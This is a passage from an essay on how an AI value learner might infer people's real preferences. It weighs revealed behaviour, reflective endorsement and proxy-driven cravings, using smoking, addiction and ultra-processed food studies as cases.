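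Their test case is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front, just as Joe does. Removing Joe's errors would then not uncover a stable preference for cake or fruit.

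In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it does not show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that economists can correct people's preferences without imagining an inner agent, if they understand rationality as how preferences fit together rather than how a person reasons. This avoids the strange psychology, but valuing the mug at $3.12 throughout is as consistent as valuing it at $7.12 throughout, so consistency alone would not determine which figure a learner should use. Sugden continues to defend the original criticism in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*.

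The criticism applies less to addiction than to everyday choices, such as whether to eat cake. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two conflicting systems may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or a former user who avoids cues. They are more skeptical when economists extend such models to everyday inconsistencies. A learner could reasonably look for a hidden preference to quit in a smoker who keeps trying to stop, but be wrong to look for a hidden preference in someone who scrolls through a feed when it is open and reads a book when that is closer. The learner should be able to record that the second person has no settled preference.

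### Extra assumptions a designer could add

Designers have to add something to the behavioral data. One option is to learn people's biases on tasks where their goal is known, then use those biases to infer their goals on other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were optimal, and others were present-biased, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type was simulated with and without random noise.

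A neural network learned how each type planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Shah and colleagues scored it by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on those inferences:

| What the learner assumed about planning | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
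| Learned without known goals, starting from near-rational planning | 86.4% |
| Noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learned without known goals or a near-rational start | 2.6% |

The last row roughly matches what one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, since that learner had almost no information about which explanations were sensible. For naive, present-biased people with noisy choices, who most resemble the smoker, learning from known goals scored 98.5 percent, while assuming noisy rationality scored 77.3 percent.

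However, the network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated people were optimal, an exact model of their planning scored 98.1 percent, and the two learned versions scored about 87 and 86 percent. Shah and colleagues considered this loss larger than the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact model scored only 8.7 percent when the people were noisily rational, because it no longer matched how they planned. Better neural planners could reduce the loss from imprecision, so that loss is not a deep objection to the method.

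A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes people plan in the same way on both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect real people to have different biases in different domains. A learner could find out how a smoker plans by watching them play chess or drive to work, where the goal is fairly clear. But those tasks don't involve nicotine, so they may not show how the smoker responds to a pack of cigarettes on the table. To study the relevant errors, the designer would need tasks that involve smoking and have a known goal, but the smoker's goal is in dispute.

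Statements of regret are easier to collect and more relevant. They can also distinguish people whose behavior is the same, such as two heavy smokers when only one wishes they had never started. For Bernheim and Rangel, a person's report that they overlooked or misunderstood something is a reason to treat their choice as suspect. But many smokers know the risks and regret smoking anyway, so their regret does not meet that standard. Regret also needs interpreting, since a person may express it because they made an error, because a reasonable gamble turned out badly, or because their doctor is present. Asking people to reflect first, or to back their words with a commitment that requires some sacrifice, could make such statements more informative, but the learner would still have to assume that these conditions reveal what people want.

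Evidence about beliefs and attention is useful because a person's beliefs can be wrong whatever the person wants. If a smoker thinks that filters make cigarettes harmless, a learner can identify the error without taking a view on how much the smoker should value health. Similarly, some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and Infante and colleagues concede that a customer who pays more for the same amount has probably made a mistake. They see no such objective ranking of an apple and a Mars bar.

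Beliefs about craving are harder to check. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. All of them were choosing for the same familiar situation, but those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings when they aren't having them, and suggest that sixteen-year-olds who try cigarettes may do the same. The experiment is good evidence that at least some of the addicts misjudged the future, but the price difference alone doesn't show whether the recently dosed addicts bid too little or those in withdrawal bid too much. A test of beliefs would also miss the error of someone who predicts their cravings perfectly but still gives in to them against their wishes.

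A designer who trusts none of this evidence fully can have the learner keep several models in play. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that a smoker wants to smoke and that they want to quit, and values its options like this:

| | If they want to smoke | If they want to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an extra carton | +2 | −4 |
| Buy the usual pack and some patches | +1 | +1 |
| Hide the cigarettes | −4 | +2 |

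With these numbers, buying the pack and the patches has the highest expected value whenever the probability that the smoker wants to quit is between one in six and five in six. The learner can therefore act sensibly without knowing whether the smoker wants to quit, and it avoids the confident errors that come from committing to a wrong model. Similarly, when people disagree about which choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel recommend checking whether the conclusion changes when those choices are left out.

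Keeping several models still requires the designer to choose which ones to include and how probable each is at the start. If two models predict the same behavior, no amount of observation changes the relative probabilities the designer gave them. If the designer gave every reward function and its opposite equal probability, the expected value of every action would be zero, and the learner would have no reason to choose one action over another.

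### The assumptions people share

People infer each other's wants every day, and they often agree. A woman whose brother has tried to quit smoking five times does not seriously consider that he hates everything he does. Mindermann and Armstrong discuss this apparent objection to their theorem. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these assumptions normative and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone.

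The theorem therefore still holds, but the reply makes it much less discouraging. A learner needs the assumptions that people already use, not a solution to a problem that no human can solve. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a small set of these assumptions would let it infer the rest from data. Designers could state some of them directly. For example, the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would alone exclude the woman who always does what she hates most.

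Shared assumptions help less where people disagree. Nearly everyone would reject the idea that parents who get up at night are trying to maximize their own pleasure and failing. But people split almost evenly over whether Evans and colleagues' donut-eating diner really preferred the cafe, and economists who have studied smoking for decades still disagree about whether smokers are making a mistake. A learner that adopted people's common assumptions would have good reason to reject the strangest explanations of human behavior, but for many smokers it would still have to choose between explanations that reasonable people accept.

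## The view that true preference is what a person endorses on reflection

Even with the assumptions people share, a value learner often has two plausible explanations for why someone smokes: he wants to smoke, or he wants to quit and keeps failing. Some philosophers and AI researchers would let the smoker decide which is right, because they think a person's true preference is the one they endorse after thinking it over, even if they usually act on a different desire.

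The idea owes much to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was asking what makes someone a person and when a person's will is free. A value learner that used his account to identify the true preferences an assistant should serve would be putting it to a new use.

### Frankfurt's addicts

In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as the desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act. A person has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be their will, as when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him.

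Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it is like to want the drug. The doctor wants to feel that desire but may have no wish to take the drug, and he might even make sure he couldn't. A value learner that gave him the drug because he said he wanted to want it would have misunderstood him.

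Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt then describes addicts who have the same physical addiction and inevitably give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides, the addict makes that desire more truly his own, so he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to renew it.

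A learner that recorded only drug use could not tell these men apart. If it also had data on what each man endorsed, it would discount the unwilling addict's drug use as evidence of his preferences, however regular the use, and help him abstain. It could still take his craving into account. As Gary Watson (1975) observes in *Free Agency*, a desire that causes suffering gives a person a reason to get rid of it, and satisfying it is only one way to do that. A nicotine patch or a course of treatment might serve the unwilling addict better than the drug.

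On this view, the willing addict would get his drug and Becker and Murphy's rational smoker would get his cigarettes. The smoker would gladly accept a free treatment that erased the effects of his past smoking, while the willing addict would refuse it. But refusing treatment does not prove that someone is a willing addict, since a smoker like Steinhardt and Evans's Bob might refuse it out of denial.

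The standard gives no answer for the wanton addict, so the learner would have to rely on his behavior or on some other idea of what is good for him. This problem extends beyond addiction, because Frankfurt thinks adults also act wantonly some of the time. Many people have probably never considered whether they want to be moved by the urge to check their phone. But the learner shouldn't assume that everyone who acts without a struggle is a wanton, because, as Frankfurt points out, some people who want to be kind are kind without effort or forethought.

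### Why a higher-order desire should count for more

Watson asked what gives second-order volitions special authority. They are desires too, so a second-order volition just adds another competing desire to the conflict. An addict could want to act on his desire to abstain and also want to act on his craving, and not care which of these second-order desires wins, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins. Appealing to third-order desires raises the same difficulty.

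Frankfurt had anticipated part of this objection. He thought a person could stop the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one desire, which settles in advance any question about higher orders. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If commitment is what matters, the desire's order is irrelevant, and a person can commit directly to a course of action.

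Watson's own account separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and ends they would say make for a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which desire they want to act on. A smoker who judges that his health is worth more than cigarettes will, because of that judgment, also want his desire to abstain to win.

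According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt came to hold in later articles that having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of these elements rather than others. Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which the person has no interest in changing things. This stops the regress without an arbitrary decision, since a satisfied person has no conflict left to resolve. But someone who has failed to quit smoking ten times may lose interest in changing because he is worn out, and it would be odd to conclude that he now wholeheartedly wants to smoke.

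Watson's version has two practical advantages for a learner. People can answer "Is this worth it to you?" more easily than a question about which of their desires should be effective. The learner can also check their answers against their behavior, because Watson holds that a person's claim to value something fails if they are never inclined to act on it in suitable circumstances. A learner would have little reason to believe a smoker who says that his health comes first but has never hesitated over a cigarette or looked into quitting. Watson admits, however, that valuing is not easy to distinguish from desiring by behavior alone.

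### When the judgment is a worse guide than the act

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn Jim in, and he blames his own weakness for not doing so. Acting against one's own best judgment is called akrasia. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, in which what the person does is better than what their judgment recommends (quoted in Llobera, 2017, *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona*). A learner that took Huck's considered judgment as his true preference would help him turn Jim in.

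Arpaly makes a similar argument about rationality in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. In a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, she argues that following one's best judgment can be seriously irrational when acting against it would be only trivially so. In one of her examples, Emily believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and unhappy for reasons that are also good reasons to leave, and she eventually leaves, still thinking she shouldn't. A learner that blocked her resignation letter as a lapse would have kept her in a career that didn't suit her.

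Defenders of the reflective standard can reply that Huck has not reflected well enough. He took his view of slavery from his society, and if he thought harder about Jim, he might come to endorse what he did. This is plausible, but it changes the standard. The learner would serve the judgment Huck would reach under better conditions, and it would need a way to work out what that judgment is.

The case is also limited evidence about preferences, because Arpaly and Schroeder are mainly interested in whether Huck deserves praise. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of theories on which people are responsible for conduct that reveals their true values, whether or not they endorse or even know about those values. Philosophers often cite cases like Huck's to support these theories. The paper concludes that defenders of the approach behind them, which judges people by the quality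 of their will, should stop talking about real selves.

Huck's case does not show that the smoker's behavior is a better guide than his judgment. Huck is responding to something that matters, his friend's freedom, even though his principles leave it out. When a man lights a cigarette because someone nearby lit one, his act may not reflect anything he cares about. A learner should therefore look at what the person is responding to in both the act and the judgment before it overrules either.

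### Endorsement that comes from shame

Frankfurt does not restrict how people form second-order volitions. He allows them to be capricious, and they need not be moral judgments. Someone may therefore reject a desire only because others have taught them to be ashamed of it. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no merit at all in acting on them. By Frankfurt's standard, he resembles the unwilling addict, and a learner that helped him suppress those desires would give him what he endorses.

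Watson's distinction deals with some of these cases. People can absorb an aversion from their upbringing, express it in moral language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they go against it, yet see no justification for it on reflection. Watson thinks such people don't value acting on the aversion. Someone with a puritan upbringing may judge sexual pleasure worth pursuing and still feel guilty about it. A learner should therefore not treat guilt about a pleasure as proof that the person rejects it on reflection.

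That doesn't help the man who really has concluded that his desires are evil. To set his judgment aside, a learner would have to predict that he would abandon it if he had better information or had grown up among different people. That prediction might well be right, but the learner would be overruling both his behavior and his considered opinion.

With smoking, the pressure is milder and harder to detect. A smoker may tell his doctor that he wants to quit because that is what patients say to doctors. The learner could compare this with what he says to friends who smoke, but he may want their approval too.

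### Endorsement that shifts with craving

Watson notes that a strong desire can color a person's judgment, so that the object seems worth having only while the desire lasts. Gary Badger and colleagues tested how craving affects the value that opioid users place on a dose. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their eight-week study of 13 people who had been addicted to heroin and were now taking buprenorphine, a substitute, on a controlled schedule.

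The participants made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose that they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They chose either just before a scheduled dose, when they were craving, or just after it:

| State when choosing | When the extra dose would come | Median value |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a dose | In five days | $35 |
| Craving | In five days | $60 |
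| Craving | Immediately | $75 |

The $75 figure helps show which of the two advance valuations was mistaken, a question that Kőszegi and Rabin's evidence left open. It indicates what a dose is worth to these people during a craving, and the advance valuation they made while craving was much closer to $75 than the one they made when satisfied. This suggests that the satisfied participants underestimated how much they would want the dose, though the sample was only 13 people.

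This complicates any standard that relies on what people judge when they are calm. A person who isn't craving is free of the desire's influence but may also have forgotten how strong it is. *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* reports a similar result for food. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The errors were about the same size, so people were no more accurate in the calmer state.

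However, these studies measured how much people would give up for something, not whether they approved of wanting it. The unwilling addict could pay $75 for a dose and still wish he didn't want it. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, methadone patients who were motivated to get treatment generally bid less for things they associated more closely with drugs, but this tendency weakened when their craving rose. Their general reluctance fits a settled wish to stay off drugs, and their bids during cravings fit a competing desire.

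A learner also can't apply one correction to every kind of craving. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) calculated effects from 23 studies of whether deprivation makes people and animals less patient, in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*. The effects were mixed overall, but large for opioid deprivation and small for sleep deprivation.

Watson offers a partial test. If a person regrets, both before and after feeling a desire, that it sways their judgment, the learner has some reason to discount what they say while they feel it. But a smoker in withdrawal may say that he was fooling himself on Sunday when he promised to quit. If he rejects in each state what he judged in the other, the learner needs another reason to prefer one judgment, such as that it lasts longer or rests on better information.

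### Proposals for value learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would give him box B.

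Extrapolation offers a solution for both Huck and the unwilling addict. Huck would know more about the people his society enslaves, and the addict would be more the person he wishes he were. But these improvements can conflict. If the man who thinks his desires are the devil's work became more the person he wishes he were, he would be even stricter with himself, unless better knowledge changed that wish first. The proposal describes what an AI should aim at, but the AI would still have to predict how someone's views would change, and nobody can observe the idealized person to check the prediction.

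Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on the no-free-lunch theorem, proposes something closer to an algorithm in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. Armstrong starts with the preferences a person's behavior reveals and corrects them with a bias term that depends entirely on the person's meta-preferences. An influence on behavior therefore counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one, at some level. For example, prejudice counts as a bias in someone who doesn't want to be prejudiced.

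Reflective endorsement could settle the case of the smoker who always lit up when there was coffee on the table and seldom did otherwise, which cue data left open. If he says that coffee shouldn't affect whether he smokes, the learner can rely on the occasions without it and infer that he would rather abstain. If he says that a cigarette with coffee is one of the joys of his day, there is no bias to remove. By the same rule, the learner shouldn't treat the retired man's habit of doing the crossword most mornings as a bias, since he doesn't think that seeing the newspaper leads him to act against his preferences.

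Higher-order preferences can be wrong as well. Armstrong gives the example of someone who thinks that the options they don't choose shouldn't affect their choice, but who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, a choice that depends on the size of the other slices. They would probably decide on reflection that their choice was fine and the principle too simple. In Armstrong's simple model, higher-order preferences always override lower ones. He suggests that weighing them against each other might be better, but says it isn't clear how.

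Armstrong also worries that the AI could influence the answers. The same smoker would probably respond differently to "Do you want to be a slave to nicotine?" and "Do you want to give up something you enjoy?" He suggests using data that the AI cannot affect, such as the person's behavior over the past year. But if the AI must infer what the person would have endorsed during that year, it can still shape the result through its choice of hypothetical questions. Armstrong recommends staying close to the meta-preferences people hold most strongly, because the AI's formal model might leave out something important.

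De Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer values from other values could help a learner predict what someone would endorse. It treats many values as means to more basic ones. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference the person expects it to make to everything else they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x

Suppose someone values years of smoking at 5 for their own sake, and serious illness at −100 compared with staying healthy. If she thinks smoking raises her chance of illness by 2 percentage points, its impact is −2 and its total value is +3. If the true figure is 20 points, the impact is −20 and the total is −15. So the learner can predict that she would change her mind if she knew the true risk, even if it has never seen her turn down a cigarette.

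De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these values the AI should act on. The learner would supply the cigarettes under Frankfurt's standard, applied to what she endorses now, but under Yudkowsky's it would respect what she would want if she knew more. Telling her the facts and seeing what she decides would often be better than either, and would also test the prediction.

### Whether reflection rules out hedonism

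The reflective standard removes some of the evidence for hedonism. A learner that discounts the unwilling addict's drug use can no longer treat it as a sign that he values pleasure above his health. His wish to abstain is also some evidence that he cares about things other than pleasure, although he might want to quit only because he expects a more pleasant life without the drug.

Other people endorse their pleasures. The willing addict is an extreme case, but Watson argues that ordinary appetites can be among the most worthwhile parts of a person's life. Most people would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules met all their nutritional needs and they never felt hungry again. A learner that assumed people would reject every bodily pleasure on reflection would badly misjudge their preferences. But people who value good meals on reflection may also value their friends and their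 work, so endorsing pleasure doesn't make them hedonists.

Reflection could also lead to hedonism. Bentham thought carefully about what has value and concluded that only pleasure does. If everyone would reach that conclusion with more knowledge and more time to think, an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would promote pleasure, and by this standard that would not be a mistake. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, and he can give no further reason for hating pain. A learner that traced values back in this way might find that many of them rest on pleasure and pain. But De Font-Reaulx regards the idea that people's basic values consist of pleasure and pain as empirically implausible.

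The standard offers the least protection when people haven't reflected at all. If someone has never thought about whether they want to spend their evenings scrolling, the learner's only evidence is the scrolling, which it may still attribute to a love of pleasure. The learner could ask them, but they might form an opinion only in response to the question, and its wording could influence that opinion.

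## The view that people are captured by proxies for what they want

Someone who scrolls through a social media feed every evening may want something, such as company, that the feed doesn't supply. On the proxy view, the feed triggers a response that used to lead people to company. This can happen even to a person who plans well and has good self-control. A value learner could therefore correct for present bias and every other error it was designed to handle, and still be wrong about what the person wanted.

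### Red spots and giant eggs

The idea comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen's mid-twentieth-century experiments on birds. Gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's bill, and the parent normally responds by regurgitating food. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that in yellow-legged gulls, the number of pecks is highly correlated with the amount of feeding. But in the classic experiments, which *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* summarizes, herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false bill with an exaggerated red spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong color.

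Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. A learner that watched the chicks might infer that they value red spots. That inference would predict their pecking very well, but a chick given only the things it pecked most often would starve.

A stimulus isn't necessarily supernormal just because it is louder, brighter or sweeter than its natural counterpart. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows to see whether the parents would bring more food. They did not, and the males brought less.

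### How far the idea extends to people

To show that a product is a supernormal stimulus for people, researchers must identify a natural object, identify a feature of it that the product exaggerates, and measure a stronger response to the product. Food comes closest to meeting this standard. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people found foods with a roughly equal blend of fat and carbohydrate, such as croissants, more rewarding than foods with the same calories mainly from fat (cheese) or carbohydrate (pretzels). Other researchers have replicated this result in the United States and Britain.

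There is also good evidence that opiates act as proxies, although they work by chemistry rather than appearance. Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, point out that heroin mimics the body's own opioids, which help regulate eating. They argue that forming habits was often a sensible way for animals to learn where to find good food, and that heroin triggers the same learning without the food. They see harmful addiction as an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped people's ancestors causes harm in a changed environment. They acknowledge that a theory based on opiates may not apply to other addictions.

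The argument about gambling and media is mostly by analogy. A slot machine might exploit a tendency to keep trying when success seems close, and a feed might exploit an interest in what other people think. Both suggestions are plausible, but a slot machine has no clear natural counterpart, so nobody can compare people's responses to the two as Tinbergen compared chicks' responses to the bills.

### Eating more without enjoying it more

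The best human test concerns ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. Some writers have suggested that companies engineer them to be supernormally appetizing. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The two diets offered the same total calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt. The researchers served about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

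People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. Their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that people can eat about a fifth more without reporting a clear increase in pleasure. It had too few people to show that the diets were equally pleasant, since the true gap could be as large as about 11 points.

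If a learner judged how much people valued a meal by how much they ate, it would infer that they strongly preferred ultra-processed food. If "pleasure" were the only feature it had that could explain this preference, it would also infer that the food was much more pleasant, which the people eating it did not report. A hedonist could fairly reply that a larger helping of equally pleasant food gives more pleasure in total, but the learner would then need evidence that people kept eating for the extra pleasure.

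People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, so they may have taken in more before they felt full. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, matched for how much people liked them, but with textures that made people eat quickly on one and slowly on the other. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and differences in liking did not explain the gap. They rated their liking after a single bite at the start of each meal, so the ratings could have missed a difference that emerged later. Even so, this is better evidence than Hall and colleagues' trial that intake can change while pleasure stays the same, because both diets were ultra-processed.

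It also weakens the comparison with Tinbergen's gulls. The chicks pecked more because the red spot was a stronger signal, but people may eat more soft food simply because it is quicker to eat.

### What the other food trials add

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, ran a longer trial with 55 adults in England, who ate each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed official health advice, and participants lost weight on both, about 2 percent of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1 percent on ultra-processed food. They rated the diets similarly overall but rated the flavors of the minimally processed one lower, so pleasure may explain some of the difference in weight loss here. They also reported a larger improvement in control over cravings on the minimally processed diet, despite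 losing more weight on it.

Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed diet. Some may have left to avoid the cooking, since participants rated the minimally processed diet worse for delivery and preparation. A learner that took these choices at face value would infer that people preferred ultra-processed food.

Researchers disagree about what the trials show taken together. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) describes the results as consistently showing higher intake and weight on ultra-processed food. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, replies that none of the four direct comparisons isolates processing as the cause. In a Japanese trial, for example, nine men ate about 814 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, but that diet also had less fiber.

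Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, are even more skeptical. One newer trial they review, from 2025, found no difference in how much men ate on the two diets. A year-long trial in adults and a 2026 trial in Brazilian children found no meaningful effect on weight, but many people dropped out of both, and neither produced a large, lasting difference in what the groups ate. Rutigliani and colleagues also point out that intake on Hall and colleagues' ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories a day, and calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. They may be right, but the gap was still 459 calories a day in the second week, and nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

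*Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the most recent trial, which measured the body's response to single meals. An ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients, and the metabolic differences were correlated with brain responses to pictures of food. This suggests that processing can matter in ways a nutrition label doesn't capture, but not that it makes people overeat.

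For a value learner, whether the amount people eat is a good measure of their pleasure matters more than whether food processing causes obesity. Rutigliani and colleagues doubt most claims against ultra-processed food, and they also reject the claim that people overeat it because it is unusually delicious.

### What a person who craves sweets wants

If someone craves sweets, they might want the sweetness, the pleasure it gives, the nourishment that sweetness used to signal, or whatever evolution selected the craving for, which is ultimately having descendants. Each answer would lead a learner to do something different:

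| What the person wants | What the learner would offer | What would support this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Anything sweet, including sugar-free candy | They turn down equally pleasant things that aren't sweet |
| Pleasure | Whatever they would enjoy most, sweet or not | They lose interest if the taste remains but the pleasure goes |
| Nourishment | A good meal | They lose interest on learning that a food has no nutritional value |
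| Descendants | Whatever would leave them the most descendants | They change their plans on learning what that is |

Only the second answer moves the learner toward hedonism, and only as far as sweets are concerned.

Studies of drugs that block opioids come close to the test in the second row. Smith and Tasnádi report that these drugs make people rate tasty food as less pleasant but don't reduce how hungry they say they are. People given the drugs also tend to eat less. Pleasure therefore seems to affect how much people eat, but hunger is not just a desire for pleasure. On the other side, many heroin users stop taking naltrexone, one of these blockers, to feel heroin's pleasure again, which is some evidence that pleasure is at least part of what they want. The neuroscience of wanting and liking is relevant to how often this is true of addiction.

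Brunstrom and colleagues found some evidence that people want nourishment when they reanalyzed the meals from Hall and colleagues' study. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57 percent more food by weight than on the ultra-processed diet, but fewer calories. They left much of the steak, pasta and cream and filled up on fruit and vegetables, including some very large portions of spinach and green beans. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, which on the unprocessed diet came mostly from low-calorie foods. Manufacturers add vitamins to many ultra-processed foods, so people on the ultra-processed diet could get vitamins and calories together.

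Brunstrom and colleagues say that further research has to confirm this explanation. People also ate 99 percent of the blueberries and only 25 percent of the side salad, which suggests that taste mattered too. If the explanation is right, people can pursue nourishment without knowing it, and a learner that recorded only calories and pleasantness would miss this.

### Why evolution's aim is not automatically the person's

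People like sugar because ancestors who liked it ate more ripe fruit and left more descendants. Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, warns against treating this history as the person's goal. A taste bud is a sensor connected to brain circuits that make a person want similar food again. It does not represent descendants, and today it may lead a person to eat so many sweets that they have fewer children. He borrows a description of organisms from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who call them "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

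The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the difference with diet. If taste buds aimed at reproductive success, people who had too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Brunstrom and colleagues' results suggest that appetite may adjust slightly in this way. But an appetite that responds to vitamins would still be an evolved mechanism, not a desire for descendants. Symons (1990) makes the related point in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about how selection shaped its design, not about how many children its owner has.

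A biologist could object that organisms behave as if they were maximizing their expected number of descendants, given what their ancestors' world was like. This often helps explain why an animal has its drives, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular person will do next. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man whose hunger leads him to open his fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. If there were no cheese, he would look for other food. Because he adjusts his plan to satisfy his hunger, a learner should infer that satisfying it is his aim, whatever explains why he gets hungry.

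Some philosophers connect desire more closely to biology. On Ruth Millikan's account, roughly, what a desire is for depends on which effects of past desires of that kind explain why they survived. The usual example is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing, including a pellet. Millikan would say that the frog's perception represents food, because catching food helped its ancestors. By the same reasoning, a craving for sweets might be a desire for nourishment, which a diet soda would not satisfy, no matter how much the person enjoyed it.

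It is hard to say what a craving for sweetness is for, because sweetness led to sugar, sugar to energy, energy to survival and survival to children, and selection depended on every step. A philosopher who says the craving is for nourishment needs a reason to choose that step over the others. Millikan's account leaves room for aims that people acquire by learning and reasoning, so it does not imply that everyone secretly wants descendants. Even if the account is right about what a craving is for, it doesn't follow that an assistant should give someone that thing when they have asked for a diet soda.

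### People who knowingly take the proxy

People who buy diet soda usually know that it has almost no calories, and may buy it for that reason. A value learner that took nourishment to be their real aim would treat the purchase as a mistake and replace the soda with juice. It is far more plausible that they want something sweet to drink. They may also want nourishment, but they get that from other food.

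Contraception is an even clearer case against treating what evolution selected for as what the person wants. Couples who use it know they are preventing pregnancy, and would feel wronged by an assistant that quietly stopped ordering it. Their choice doesn't show that they want only pleasure, since they may also want closeness, and many of them want children later. Adoptive parents knowingly devote years to a child who may not carry any of their genes. A learner that treated this child as a proxy for a biological one would dismiss one of the strongest attachments in the parents' lives as an error.

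A learner should call something a proxy only if there is some sign that the person wants what it stands in for and would object to going without that. It isn't enough that the person's response evolved for another purpose, since that is probably true of much that people enjoy, including novels and music.

### When people feel cheated

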